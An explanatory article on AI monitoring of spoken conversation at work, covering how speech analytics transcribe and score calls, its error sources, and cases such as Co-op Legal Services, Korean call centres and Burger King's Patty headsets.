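# AI monitoring of spoken conversation in workplaces and schools

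## How does software turn talk into a score?

Speech monitoring is the automated recording and analysis of what people say aloud at work or in school. Call centres buy it as speech analytics, software that transcribes, searches and scores conversations. Restaurants and offices use related products, such as meeting assistants, which join or record a meeting, transcribe it, and then summarise or rate it. Schools use the software in classrooms and around their buildings. At work, speech monitoring is one form of electronic performance monitoring, which covers any use of technology to observe, record and assess how employees work.

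Long before software analyzed calls, supervisors listened to a small share of them. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) reports that human evaluators typically reviewed under 5% of calls. *From speech to insights*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, gives less than 2%, and an average of two to four checks per agent (the employee who takes the calls) per month. Both figures come from companies with an interest in making human review look inadequate, though they roughly agree. By March 2024, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, was offering automatic evaluation of up to 100% of customer interactions (AWS, 2024). Complete coverage raises the worry of a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech because they think somebody may record it or hold it against them. A few spot checks a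 month hardly raised this worry.

An invented call will show the stages between talk and score. A woman rings a heating company because her boiler has failed for the third time this winter. The agent says good morning and asks how to help. "It's off again," the customer replies in a flat voice. "Great." She adds that the last engineer was rude. "I'm sorry he told you to calm down," says the agent, who has the complaint on screen. "I did book the engineer for today." The agent promises to text her when the van sets out and says, "Have a nice afternoon." The call takes ninety seconds, and most supervisors listening in would think the agent had done fine.

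### From sound to transcript

The agent's headset picks up one voice and the telephone line delivers the other. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) then turns the recorded speech into text. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) explains that older systems chained together separate models of speech sounds, pronunciation and word order, while current ones use a single model that developers train on years' worth of audio and matching transcripts. Both kinds of system guess the most probable string of words given the sounds, so a mumbled phrase tends to come out as a plausible phrase, with nothing to mark it as doubtful. The recordings in the study included 69 stretches of speech that the researchers could not make out themselves. The software supplied words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without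 marking the gap.

Suppose the software transcribes the agent's "I did book the engineer for today" as "I didn't book in the engineer today". The standard measure of such damage is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

The software replaced "did" with "didn't" (a substitution), dropped "for" (a deletion) and added "in" (an insertion). The agent spoke seven words, so the WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 7, or about 43%. WER can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors, as Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Word Error Rate*.

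The formula gives every error the same weight. If the software had only dropped "for", the sentence would have scored 1/7, about 14%, and kept its meaning. It would have scored the same if the software had only changed "did" to "didn't", but the agent would then appear to admit never making the booking. Harrington and colleagues found the same error ("I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that") in recordings of thirteen young British men. In their data, 88.5% of substitutions failed to keep the original meaning. Of all substitutions, 26.5% changed the meaning while still making sense and sounding something like what the speaker had said, so someone who reads only the transcript has little chance of spotting them.

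Even so, recognition has improved greatly. Harrington and colleagues put the WER of the best systems of 2005 at around 20–30%. The leaders on a popular public ranking now average about 4.4%. The top system gets around 2% on speech read aloud and 5–12% on spontaneous speech, the kind heard in call centres and classrooms. Noise, overlapping voices and accent can raise the error rate.

An average error rate also doesn't show how a system fails. Mansoor and colleagues observe that a WER of 9% might mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one sentence missing from an otherwise clean text. Two commercial services in their tests, from Zoom and OpenAI, had nearly identical rates on English read in a quiet room (7.4% and 7.3%). On whispered English the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, mostly because Zoom's service left words out. Few agents whisper, and the whispered set had only 16 messages from one reader,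 but a larger set with 107 speakers also showed some services losing far more whispered words than others. Sometimes words are lost before recognition starts, because many set-ups include a voice activity detector, a small model that detects whether a stretch of audio contains speech. When the researchers used one to remove audio it classed as silence, the WER of the open model Whisper on the whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%.

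The transcript still needs speaker labels. Working out who said what is called speaker separation, or diarization. It is easy when the agent and the customer are on separate audio channels, and AWS's Call Analytics accepts only such recordings, according to *Analyzing call center audio with Call Analytics*. When both voices share one channel, the software has to separate them by sound and then decide which voice belongs to whom. The method can be quite crude. *Dialogue to Detection* (2026) describes an insurance-fraud detection system that labels the first speaker as the agent and the second as the customer. If that fails, the system can look for the scripted openings that agents use.

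Meetings and lessons are harder because they have more voices. Researchers add up the speech the software missed, the speech it marked where there was none, and the speech it credited to the wrong person, and express the total as a share of speaking time. On clean meeting recordings in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026), the best system had an error of 18.3%, including 5.7 points from speech credited to the wrong person. Four commercial transcription services had errors above 40%. Most of that was missed speech, partly because their output leaves the gaps between words unlabelled, so the total overstates the problem. Speaker confusion, which was 4–12% for those four, matters more for scoring people because it puts one person's words on another person's record. Knowing which device a voice came from helps a great deal. In online Spanish classes, *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026)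 reports errors of roughly 11–19% for software that inferred the speaker from sound, against 2.6% (on a somewhat different measure) for Zoom's own participant labels.

Ordinary word error rate (WER) compares one string of words with another, without checking who said them. A transcript could have every word right and still attribute the customer's complaint to the agent. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) notes that conversations between several people need a more elaborate definition of WER.

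### Analysing the words and the voice

The simplest analysis is keyword spotting, which searches the transcript for listed words and phrases and can flag a phrase that is missing as well as one that occurs. Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, reviewed the documentation of Genesys, a leading vendor of call-centre software. The example phrases in the documentation include greetings agents should use and expressions employers may consider inappropriate, such as "calm down" and "I just work here".

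The heating call triggers that second list, although the agent said "calm down" only while apologising for what the engineer had said. This is reported speech, meaning words a speaker attributes to someone else, whether quoted or paraphrased. Philosophers make a related distinction between using a word to say something and mentioning it in order to talk about it. A plain phrase list cannot detect reported speech, mention or negation. In McKinsey's example, a customer who says "I am not very happy with your service" is put in the wrong category because the dictionary contains "very happy". Keyword spotting works best on fixed wording, such as a compulsory disclaimer, and anyone can see afterwards which words triggered it.

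Sentiment analysis labels words or a whole conversation as positive, negative or neutral, usually from the transcript. In the Genesys software that Christl examined, an employer could assign points to phrases, and the system added them up. One sample report gave the customer −30 and the agent +27, for a call total of −3. "Great" is one of the example positive terms, so a system using such a list would raise the heating customer's score for her bitter "Great". Scales also differ between vendors. AWS lets managers search for calls by score on a scale from −5 to +5. A −3 would be a bad call on that scale, but in the Genesys report it meant that the scores of an upset customer and a soothing agent nearly cancelled out.

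So far the software has used only the text, which loses tone of voice. The recording also captures how loud each person was, how fast they spoke, who interrupted whom, and how long the silences lasted. AWS's *Beispiel für Ausgabedateien für Contact Lens Konversationsanalysen für einen Anruf*, a page of its German documentation, shows a sample output file that lists the agent's pace as 239 words a minute and the customer's as 163, and gives each turn a loudness score and a sentiment label. Pace and loudness are measurements, and a person with a stopwatch could check the pace. Speech emotion recognition goes further and infers a speaker's emotion from features of the voice such as pitch, loudness and pace. That is a much bigger claim, because an agent who talks at 239 words a minute may be nervous, behind schedule, or just a fast talker.

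Analysis of the voice alone, unlike analysis of the text alone, can pick up tone but misses what the words mean. It might register the flatness of "Great" and mark the customer as displeased, but it can't determine whether the boiler or the agent displeased her. Christl retells a journalist's account of an insurance call centre where laughter over the birth of a child set off an empathy alert, and a supervisor then reviewed the call. Some vendors combine voice and text. Voci, for example, claims to mix acoustic features with sentiment scores for the words. Combining them can fill in some of what each lacks, but it also brings in the errors of both.

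Checklist scoring comes closest to what human evaluators used to do. A manager writes a list of criteria, and a language model, the type of software behind chatbots, marks the transcript against them. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) describes this method using calls from Dialpad, a business-telephone company. The model receives the transcript, a question and the allowed answers, here Yes or No. Each call has one to ten questions about service quality. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who work for the vendor Observe.AI, describe models that also write coaching notes on an agent's strengths and weaknesses.

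Here is the heating call on a four-question form, with the faulty transcript from above.

| Question on the form | Answer from the transcript | Answer from a person who heard the call |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent greet the customer? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent acknowledge the customer's concern? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent confirm the engineer's booking? | No | Yes |
| Did the agent say "Have a nice day"? | No | Yes, near enough |

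The agent gets 50% for a call that deserved close to 100%. Speech recognition caused the first lost mark, and a better language model might not recover it, since "I didn't book in the engineer today" is a normal English sentence. The manager who wrote the form caused the second. In *Evaluate performance using generative AI (preview)*, AWS warns that double quotation marks make the model look for the exact words, so "Have a nice afternoon" fails. It suggests asking whether the agent wished the customer a nice day. It also advises against highly subjective questions, such as whether the agent was attentive. Even the second question on the form has some of this problem, because the Yes depends on the words "I'm sorry", and a heartfelt apology and a bored one produce the same transcript.

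On real calls, the strongest of the 22 mostly inexpensive models that Laskar and colleagues tested matched the recorded answers to 86–88% of Yes/No questions about service quality and procedure. Nobody documented how Dialpad's staff or systems produced those answers, so the figure measures agreement with the company's records, which may be wrong. Some of the models also return a probability with each answer. When it was at least 0.9, three of them matched the recorded answer 91–96% of the time, which would let a company accept the confident answers and pass the rest to a stronger model. A thousand requests through the vendors' online services cost between $0.09 and $1.73, which explains a good deal of the move to monitoring every call.

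### Alerts, scores and the manager's screen

Software can run these analyses during the call or after it. Live prompting puts a message on the agent's or supervisor's screen while the customer is still on the line. AWS suggests an alert for when a customer says "speak to a manager", and a quality-coaching tool from Microsoft can draft the agent's next reply when it detects a broken rule. Christl cites a call-centre manager who estimated that software from the vendor CallMiner sent three to five notifications a minute. Unlike a later score, a live prompt can change the outcome of the call, but it can draw only on what has been said so far. When the heating customer says "Great", a live system can't take into account how the call ends, whereas scoring afterwards can use the whole exchange.

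After the call, the manager opens a page about it. AWS's *Analyze conversations using conversational analytics in Connect Customer Contact Lens* describes a page with a graph of the customer's sentiment over time, a chart of how long each side talked, and the transcript with personal details blacked out. If the call is scored against a checklist, there is also a completed form. In one AWS set-up, the manager asks for a suggested answer to each question and can change it. In another, announced in AWS's *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now automates agent performance evaluations using generative AI* (2024), the software fills in and submits the form, citing the points in the conversation that support each answer. A manager who has time can check these against the recording.

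What a manager does with the scores depends on whether they identify individual agents. Christl documents that Genesys dashboards offer both sortable lists of individual agents and figures for a team, a project or a whole call centre. A team total can show that customers are angry about boilers that keep failing, but on an individual's record the same anger looks like poor service. McKinsey notes that a customer who has called repeatedly about one problem may be frustrated with the company's processes rather than with the agent, and that only data from the earlier calls would reveal this. Individual scores also have greater consequences for agents. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues write that evaluation scores directly influence pay and promotion, whereas Microsoft tells customers not to use its coaching tool for decisions that affect anyone's employment, including pay.

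Scoring every call fixes one unfairness. An agent who takes 40 calls a day handles about 800 a month, and under the old method was judged on whichever two to four the supervisor happened to pick. Software that asks ten questions about every call produces 8,000 answers a month. At 87% accuracy, about 1,000 of those are wrong. If the errors affect all agents equally, they shift everyone's average by a similar amount, and agents can still be compared. But if the speech recogniser keeps turning one agent's "did" into "didn't", scoring more calls does not correct the error, and that agent's score will be stable but too low.

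## How do call centres use speech analytics?

Genesys' *Contact centre sentiment analysis* lists coaching, quality assurance and agent performance reviews among the uses of sentiment scores. A score that is always slightly too low does little harm if a manager only glances at it, but much more if it sets somebody's bonus, and the same software allows both. Christl read several thousand pages of Genesys documentation and still found it unclear how employers use such software. Most of the evidence about practice comes from staff, unions, journalists and a few researchers. People with a grievance are probably more likely to come forward, so the evidence may lean towards cases that went badly.

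### Co-op Legal Services

On 8 October 2026 the Guardian reported that Co-op Legal Services, part of the British Co-op group, was recording its staff's phone calls and scoring them with a system from OpenAI. Its call handlers answer questions about wills, estates and probate (the legal process of settling a dead person's affairs), and some callers have just lost a relative.

*Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports that the system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call, compared with at most ten questions for the Dialpad calls, and gives the call a percentage score. Managers use pass and fail scores to analyse how employees perform. Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) adds that the monitoring covers dozens of staff and began a couple of months before the Guardian's article, and that the company also uses the data to look for ways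 to sell more. The same recording of a bereaved caller can therefore be used to check quality, assess the employee and review sales.

A whistleblower described the system to the Guardian as "oppressive and dystopian". An anonymous employee said a supervisor used to listen in occasionally to check compliance, but the software now monitored "absolutely every word that you say", for several hours a day if the employee spent that long on the phone. The employee said this created distrust and called it "the thin end of the wedge". This objection to constant listening would apply even if all the scores were accurate.

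bdnews24's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026) reports that the company rejected the criticism. Caoilionn Hurley, managing director of Co-op Life Services, said AI allowed the company to review all customer conversations and give staff better-informed support, coaching and development. A spokesman told Rose that it also helped the company meet its obligations to its professional regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, and kept empathy "at the heart of the support we provide". The company said the tool helped staff but did not make decisions. It also said that nobody had made a formal complaint or raised a grievance about the system, and that staff had not criticised it in a recent survey.

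Neither side's evidence is strong. The system was about two months old, and an employee who will speak to a newspaper only anonymously is unlikely to file a grievance under their own name. But one or two anonymous employees among dozens can't establish what the rest think. The company's claim that the tool makes no decisions is also compatible with the Guardian's report, since a manager who sees "fail" beside the same name every week will form an opinion, whoever formally makes the decision. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) objected that "unaccountable computer systems should not be people's managers." In its reply to Rose, the company did not list the 50 criteria or explain what happens to someone whose calls keep failing, which is probably what matters most to the employee.

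### Pay in British call centres

The most useful British source on pay is *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026), which draws on a year-long study of call centres in telecoms and finance. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives in eight call centres. The survey and the interviews produced different kinds of finding, which could easily be confused in press summaries.

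According to the survey report, 81.3% of agents were under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis. Pannini and Benassi point out that call centres already had software that recorded calls in the late 1990s, so the figure doesn't show how many agents now receive an automatic score. The 700 people who chose to answer the survey may also not be typical of the two industries.

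In interviews, union representatives said that sentiment-related metrics could affect the variable part of pay by up to 40%. Variable pay is the part that depends on performance, so the effect on total wages is much smaller. For an agent with a basic wage of £1,900 a month and a possible bonus of £200, a 40% cut to the bonus would be £80, or about 4% of the total. That would still matter on a call-centre wage, particularly if the agent couldn't find out the reason. The 40% figure is the upper limit the representatives gave, and no payroll figures accompany it.

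Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Managers and outside developers typically reassured them that it analysed only the technical content of the conversation, which seems inconsistent with the product's name. The managers may have had another function in mind, or they may not have known. Pannini and Benassi found that many managers had only a limited understanding of how the software produced the scores. The representatives suspected that it also judged tone and penalised some accents, and that it could disadvantage neurodiverse employees. They had no test results to confirm this, but without clear criteria an agent can't rule any of it out.

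In some of the call centres, an employee could ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, but in others this was difficult. Employees appeared to feel less negative about the software where scores were easier to challenge. Being able to challenge a score plausibly explains this, but employers that allow it may well treat staff better in other ways too, and eight workplaces are too few to separate the two explanations.

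Much of this pressure predates the software. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (2026), Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe interviewed 34 call-centre workers in 2022 and early 2023. Twenty-two worked in the United Kingdom, for the telecoms company BT or the outsourcing company Teleperformance, and 12 worked for Teleperformance in Greece. Managers compiled league tables, and one worker in Greece said that her bonus depended on her statistics and two evaluations a week. Another recalled supervisors telling her that she hadn't been very empathic, that she should lower her voice, and that she should get to the point faster. A third concluded that the job was less about helping the caller than about pleasing "the system".

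So people were already marking empathy and tone, and pay already depended on the marks. Dencik and colleagues argue that workers tend to "see through" the technology and connect their complaints to the organisation's culture, its business model and their relations with managers. The researchers recruited partly through unions, and many of the BT interviewees were union members, which could encourage this view. Their argument is still useful, because many of these complaints would remain if an employer dropped automatic scoring but kept the targets, the league table and the bonus.

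When a company outsources its call centre, it may still be able to monitor the agents' calls. Christl cites a 2015 Genesys brochure about Teleperformance's monitoring platform, which promised the outsourcer's clients access to "all components of agent interactions" and real-time analysis of "emotion states". A brochure is weak evidence of daily practice, but this one suggests that a client, such as a bank, may see as much of an agent's work as the agent's employer does.

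Agents often know little about these systems. In 2024, the CWU surveyed its telecoms and financial services members about workplace technology in general. According to CWU's *T&FS*, 87% did not know what data their employer collected about them, and 77% had not given consent before their employer introduced new technology. The union has since drafted a model agreement that would require employers to be open about their AI systems and to share assessments of the systems' effects. In many of the cases Pannini and Benassi studied, employers consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the software.

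### Ranking agents in South Korea

The Korea Times' *What AI overtaking jobs looks like* draws on interviews with 15 people, including six call-centre workers, to describe how call monitoring has changed in South Korea. Previously, a team leader picked two or three of an agent's calls at random and listened to the recordings. Some companies now use AI for this, and use the results to rank agents from best to worst and to vary their pay and incentives.

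According to Kim Hyun-ju, who has worked in customer service at KB Kookmin Bank for two decades, the software checks whether an agent mixes the polite sentence ending "yo" and the more formal "da" in a ratio of about six to four. It also counts "cushion words", such as "That must have been inconvenient", and checks whether the agent's voice is pitched around the note *sol*. In one case the system took points off because it mistook the number 18 for a common swear word that sounds similar in Korean.

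These criteria are concrete enough that an agent who knew them could meet them, but a customer might not notice. An agent could keep to the six-to-four ratio and the right pitch while giving wrong information about a loan.

Supervisors also use the transcripts during calls. Kim said that if a call runs long, they open the transcript to find out what it is about, and sometimes they listen in and message the agent not to say certain things.

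Around 2022, several financial institutions introduced software that showed call centre agents a live transcript of their calls. Companies told agents to save and correct the transcripts, and some paid incentives for it. They then used the transcripts to train AI systems that answer customers, which agents had not foreseen. "I just trained AI to take my place with my own mouth," said a woman who had spent 12 years as an agent for Hana Bank. At the end of 2023, after one bank decided to hand customer service to AI, two of its subcontractors announced that they would lay off 240 agents. The bank backed down after protests from unions and politicians.

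Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports that the research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers between 2 September and 21 November 2025. After AI was introduced, average daily complaints from customers rose from 8.55 to 10.08, an increase of about 18%. While 23.7% of workers had expected AI to improve their working conditions, 60.8% said conditions had got worse. Only 1.5% reported any consultation between management and workers about introducing AI.

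The survey asked workers about AI in call centres generally, not speech monitoring specifically, and 63.1% of them had dealt with complaints caused by AI systems, which include the bots that now answer many calls first. Some of the workplaces had no AI. A union institute ran the survey, the sample is small, and the "before" figure presumably relies on workers' memories.

Bots affect agents' scores indirectly because they take the easy calls and pass on the hard ones, often with a customer who is already annoyed. One Hana Bank employee told the Korea Times that agents used to handle about 200 calls a day and now take 120 to 130, each two or three times as long. Under those conditions, an agent's average sentiment score and call length could both get worse even if the agent works as well as before. A company that compares this year's scores with last year's, or agents on hard calls with agents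 on easy ones, will partly be measuring how difficult the calls were.

### Prompts during the call

The best-known live prompting software came from Cogito, a company that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT News reported in 2016 that Cogito's software tracked the voice patterns of agents and customers in real time and gave feedback to make their conversations more productive. The company also hoped to make millions of call-centre workers happier.

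According to the AWS product listing *Cogito Dialog*, the software analyses features of conversation including turn taking, tone, tenseness, consistency, and mimicry (how much two speakers adopt each other's way of talking). It then shows notifications on the agent's screen that are supposed to help the agent speak more "competently, concisely, and compassionately". These can help agents notice that they keep interrupting, but they also divert attention from the customer.

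Verint, a larger vendor of call-centre software, completed its purchase of Cogito on 11 October 2024. Call Centre Helper's *Verint Has Acquired Cognito to Advance AI-Driven CX* puts the price at $38.2 million, with up to $23.2 million more if the business met certain targets, and notes that the deal became public through a financial filing rather than a press release. Mitchell (2024), in *Verint Acquires Cogito, Develops a Bot That Scores Live Customer Conversations*, reports that within about two months Verint had used Cogito's technology in a new bot. The bot tracks every call and scores the customer's and the agent's experience in real time, using more than 200 features of the sound and the words.

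Verint still sells live coaching, but signals that Cogito had used to advise agents now also feed a score. An agent may welcome a private hint to slow down but dislike having the same measurement count towards a rating. Opus Research, a firm of industry analysts, saw the sale as a possible sign of consolidation, with specialists struggling to stand out while the big call-centre platforms expanded their own coaching tools. If that continues, more employers will get live prompting as a feature of software they already have.

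Other live tools give agents facts without trying to change their manner. Kim and colleagues in South Korea tested a tool that transcribed calls as they happened and suggested answers to the agent. Agents' feedback on the answers was 93.1% positive, but this does not show that they served customers better, and ECS Telecom, a call-centre technology company, funded the work. Even so, agents can usually check a suggested answer against what they know about the product, which they cannot do with a message to sound warmer.

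Live analysis can also help the agent. The South Korean telecoms company KT sells a call manager that warns abusive callers and then ends the call, according to the OECD's *KT Upgrades AI Call Manager to End Abusive Calls* (2025). It protects public officials and customer service staff, who otherwise have to decide for themselves when they may hang up. The system also acts on calls that go on too long, but the benefit there is less clear, because some long callers are harassing staff while others are old or confused, or have a complicated problem.

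### Do customers and employers benefit?

Employers argue first that the old spot checks were inadequate. Tyagi, in *The Quality Intelligence Revolution*, a post on the vendor Webex's blog, considers them too narrow a basis for decisions about staff, customers and compliance. Software can also apply the same criteria to each call, whereas two supervisors may disagree about what counts as friendly. Managers can coach an agent soon after a bad call, instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample. Pannini and Benassi, who criticise the systems overall, accept that the breadth of the data makes it easier to spot recurring problems and training needs.

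Some uses of speech analytics don't require a score for each agent. LG Uplus, a South Korean telecoms company, analyses two million customer-service contacts a month, according to LG's *AI 탑재한 고객의견 분석 시스템‘VOC LAB’오픈* (2024). Any employee can search by keyword for relevant recordings, transcripts and summaries. A team that works on roaming charges, for example, can find out what confuses travellers and change the product. The team doesn't need to know which agent took each call. A drawback is that people throughout the company can listen to conversations that customers may have thought were between them and one agent.

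Most of the figures on business results come from the companies that sell the software. Christl quotes a NICE brochure about Teleperformance's Benelux business, which used NICE software on all of a large client's calls. According to the brochure, silent time fell by 40%, the average call took 20 seconds less to handle, and agents transferred 36% fewer calls. Verint advertises that a telecoms company cut 30 seconds from its calls and increased sales, gaining $79 million in benefits, and that a health insurer's net promoter score rose by 16%.

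Some of these numbers may reflect savings for the company more than better service for customers. A shorter call may mean that the agent found the answer faster, or that the agent hurried. A BT worker told Dencik and colleagues that staff rushed because they were conscious of how long a call was taking, "instead of doing what you need to do for the customer". Fewer transfers could mean that the first agent solved more problems, or that agents became reluctant to pass on calls they couldn't handle. Knowing how many customers had to ring again would help distinguish between these explanations.

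The net promoter score measures customers' opinions more directly. It is the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend a company minus the percentage who would not, so it runs from −100 to +100. A 16% rise could take a company from 50 to 58, or from 10 to 11.6, so readers need the starting score to interpret it. Vendors also choose which clients' results to advertise, and a client that buys new software often changes its training, staffing or scripts at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the software's effect.

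Evidence on staff turnover is weaker still. CXM's *Workplace Robots Aren't the Problem, Poor Leadership Is* reports that the outsourcing company ArvatoConnect surveyed 1,000 contact-centre agents in the United Kingdom and found that 26% were considering quitting. Agents complained of poor communication and training around new technology. But 94% already used AI tools every day, so the survey offers almost no comparison with agents who didn't. It also covered AI at work in general, including tools that draft emails, and many people who consider leaving a job stay in it.

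A company with twenty teams could run a fairer test without much difficulty. It could give the software to ten teams, chosen at random, and compare their repeat calls, complaints, sales and resignations with those of the other ten after six months. It could also split the ten teams with the software, so that managers of five saw individual scores and managers of the other five saw only team totals. This second split would show whether scoring individuals adds anything to what the company learns from the calls.

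## Where else at work does software listen?

On 26 February 2026, Burger King's parent company, Restaurant Brands International, announced that it was testing headsets with a built-in voice assistant, Patty, in 500 American restaurants. Drive-thru staff already wore headsets to take orders, so they did not need an additional microphone. Burger King says it wants only team totals from the system.

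### Burger King's headsets

Patty does more than listen for courtesy. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports that the assistant also recites recipes and tells the manager when the drink machine is low on Diet Coke. It also lets staff know when they are close to a sales goal, so that they can push extras harder (The Canadian Press, 2026). Patty runs on an OpenAI model and is part of a larger system, BK Assistant. According to Gizmodo's *Surveillance With a Smile*, BK Assistant pools data on stock, kitchen equipment, sales, staff schedules and drive-thru conversations.

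Thibault Roux, Burger King's chief digital officer, said the company had asked customers and franchisees (the businesses that run restaurants under its name) how to measure friendliness. It then trained the system to recognise phrases such as "welcome to Burger King", "please" and "thank you". Call centres use the same keyword spotting, which measures manners more than friendliness. A worker who greets a regular with "Morning, Dave, the usual?" may get no credit, while a bored "please pull forward, thank you" contains two of the phrases. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how the phrases turn into a score, but a worker presumably also gets no credit for a "thank you" that the transcript misses because of engine noise.

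Deseret News (2026) reports that the system listens from when a customer pulls into the drive-thru until the interaction ends. The company says the system won't listen to all of the employees' conversations. It should miss most of the chat between cars, but it could pick up a remark to a colleague while a customer is still ordering.

Press reports and the company disagree about whether Patty scores individual workers. WBUR's *AI comes to the Burger King drive-thru* (2026) describes headsets that give workers a "friendliness score", and Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* describes a politeness score for each interaction, which managers can see and compare with speed of service and order accuracy. Burger King told Durbin, "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts." It called Patty a coaching tool and described the key words as "one of many signals". Citing the BBC,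 *Burger King Uses AI to Score “Friendliness” at the Drive-Thru* (Fisher, 2026) adds that the company combines the results by team and does not intend the technology to record conversations or assess individual employees.

Both accounts could be largely right. Gizmodo reports that managers can ask Patty for a friendliness score for a restaurant or shift. The software could count phrases in each conversation and show managers only the average, which would fit the company's description. But if one person takes all the drive-thru orders during a shift, the shift's score is that person's score, and BK Assistant also holds the staff schedule.

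Larger teams give less protection than one might expect. Suppose three workers, Ana, Ben and Cal, cover the drive-thru in pairs and each takes half the orders. Shift scores average 80 for Ana and Ben, 80 for Ana and Cal, and 60 for Ben and Cal. The manager can work out that Ana scores 100 and the other two score 60 each. Real scores vary from day to day, so this would take some weeks of shifts, but the manager could do it in a spreadsheet.

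Roux's explanation partly supports the company. In an interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Burger King AI Assistant Frees Managers From Back-Office Tasks*, he said that franchisees with many restaurants can't be in all of them, and that the system shows them which ones need attention. Comparing restaurants doesn't require a score for each worker. But he also said that "listening" would help managers ensure that staff are friendly, and a manager who wants a friendlier shift will eventually have to speak to individual workers. The company's claim would be easier to judge if it published whether the system stores a score for each conversation, and whether it links that score to a headset or a login.

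Patty is said not to record conversations, but software can transcribe speech as it happens, count the phrases and delete the audio. This protects the privacy of workers and customers, but leaves a worker who disputes a low score with no recording to replay.

Reports of a national rollout often fail to distinguish BK Assistant's web and app versions from its headsets. Tom Curtis, who runs Burger King in the United States and Canada, said that BK Assistant was working in roughly 500 restaurants and would reach all 7,000 by the end of 2026. A spokesperson told Entrepreneur that the web and app versions would reach all American restaurants by then, but described the headsets as a pilot in 500. A restaurant could therefore get BK Assistant on a tablet without a headset that listens for "please". The company also planned to bring Patty to Canada in the second half of the year.

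In late November 2026, the status of Burger King's headsets was still unclear. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) listed the chain among those using or testing such technology. *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) described Patty's monitoring as if it were in normal use. Neither gave a newer count than February's 500 restaurants, about 7.6% of the chain's roughly 6,600 in the United States.

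Other restaurants had already scored individuals from audio. Chang (2024) describes Riley, a system in KFC, Taco Bell and Dairy Queen outlets that collected sound and video and tracked how often employees offered a larger size or mentioned the loyalty programme. A Riley case study on Dairy Queen advertised "individual performance scores". GZERO Media's *Watching workers* reports that Riley was in 100 American stores and also suggested bonuses. An offer of a larger size is easier to detect than friendliness, and workers can see why their employer cares about it. But scoring these offers still puts pressure on workers to make them to customers who plainly don't want more.

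Much of the monitoring in fast food doesn't involve speech. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) mentions one app that judges how warmly workers greet customers and another that measures how quickly they walk to and from their cars. Wilkins reports that at Domino's, an app called Drivosity scores each delivery from 1 to 100. Managers reprimand drivers who fall below 85, and too many low scores can lock a driver out of work. These are the harshest consequences in any of these accounts, and they are based on location data; nobody has reported a worker being fired over Patty's courtesy count.

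### Meeting assistants

Offices usually introduce the software as a convenience for the people it records. A meeting assistant may appear in a video call under a name like "John's AI Notetaker", or run inside the meeting software. Besides a transcript and summary, it can produce a list of follow-up tasks, according to PYMNTS's *Your AI Notetaker Would Like a Word* (2026). Zoom's assistant can also join meetings on competing platforms. Most people would rather use an assistant than take minutes, and colleagues who were ill or are hard of hearing get a record they would otherwise lack.

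The basic product doesn't rate anyone, but some products do. Read AI scores meetings for engagement and sentiment. Gong, which companies mostly use for sales calls, shows how much of the time the salesperson talked and how long the longest monologue lasted. Microsoft's speaker coach for Teams told presenters about their pace and filler words, and showed the report only to them. A salesperson who talks for 80% of a call with a new customer could learn something from any of these.

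Talk time is a measurement, like the pace and loudness figures in call centres, and its meaning depends on the meeting. An engineer who speaks for three minutes in an hour has 5% of the talk time, while an equal share among six people would be about 17%. The engineer can look disengaged even if those three minutes went to explaining a defect that would make the product catch fire. The measurement can also be wrong when several people share one microphone in a meeting room.

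The product and the employer's settings determine who can read the output. The organiser may keep the transcript, share it with everyone invited, or store it in a company account that administrators can search. Microsoft's business software, for example, includes search tools for legal and compliance inquiries that can cover Teams transcripts. An employee who agreed to let a bot take notes for six colleagues may not have considered who else could read them.

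Note-taking becomes monitoring when a manager searches the transcripts for information about people. Suppose a team has used an assistant for a year and has transcripts of 200 hour-long meetings. A manager who wonders who opposed last spring's reorganisation can search for "reorganisation", or ask a language model to list everyone who objected and quote them. Without the transcripts, the manager would have had to rely on memory or listen to 200 hours of recordings, if they existed. Nobody has installed anything new, and the staff get no notice that the purpose has changed. Employers like to keep the transcripts partly because the same search can settle an honest dispute about who promised what.

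Old transcripts are poorly suited to this second purpose. Someone who reads the minutes the next morning will notice if the assistant has credited John with Priya's remark, but a manager who reads them eleven months later probably won't. An employer could prevent most of this by deleting transcripts after a few weeks and letting only the people who attended read them. The employer would lose the long archive, which would matter for a project team but hardly at all for a weekly catch-up.

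### Recorders and badges that people wear

A bot in a video call appears on the list of participants, but a portable recorder gives no such warning. PYMNTS describes devices that attach to a phone, sit on a table or fit in a pocket, record without an internet connection, and upload the audio later for transcription and analysis. A company can block bots from its meetings and ban outside AI services on its laptops, but an employee's own recorder will still pick up the whole conversation from across the table. The lawyers Gregory Brown and Paul Yim, whose analysis PYMNTS cites, treat such recording mainly as a risk to employers. Recordings by meeting assistants have already led to lawsuits.

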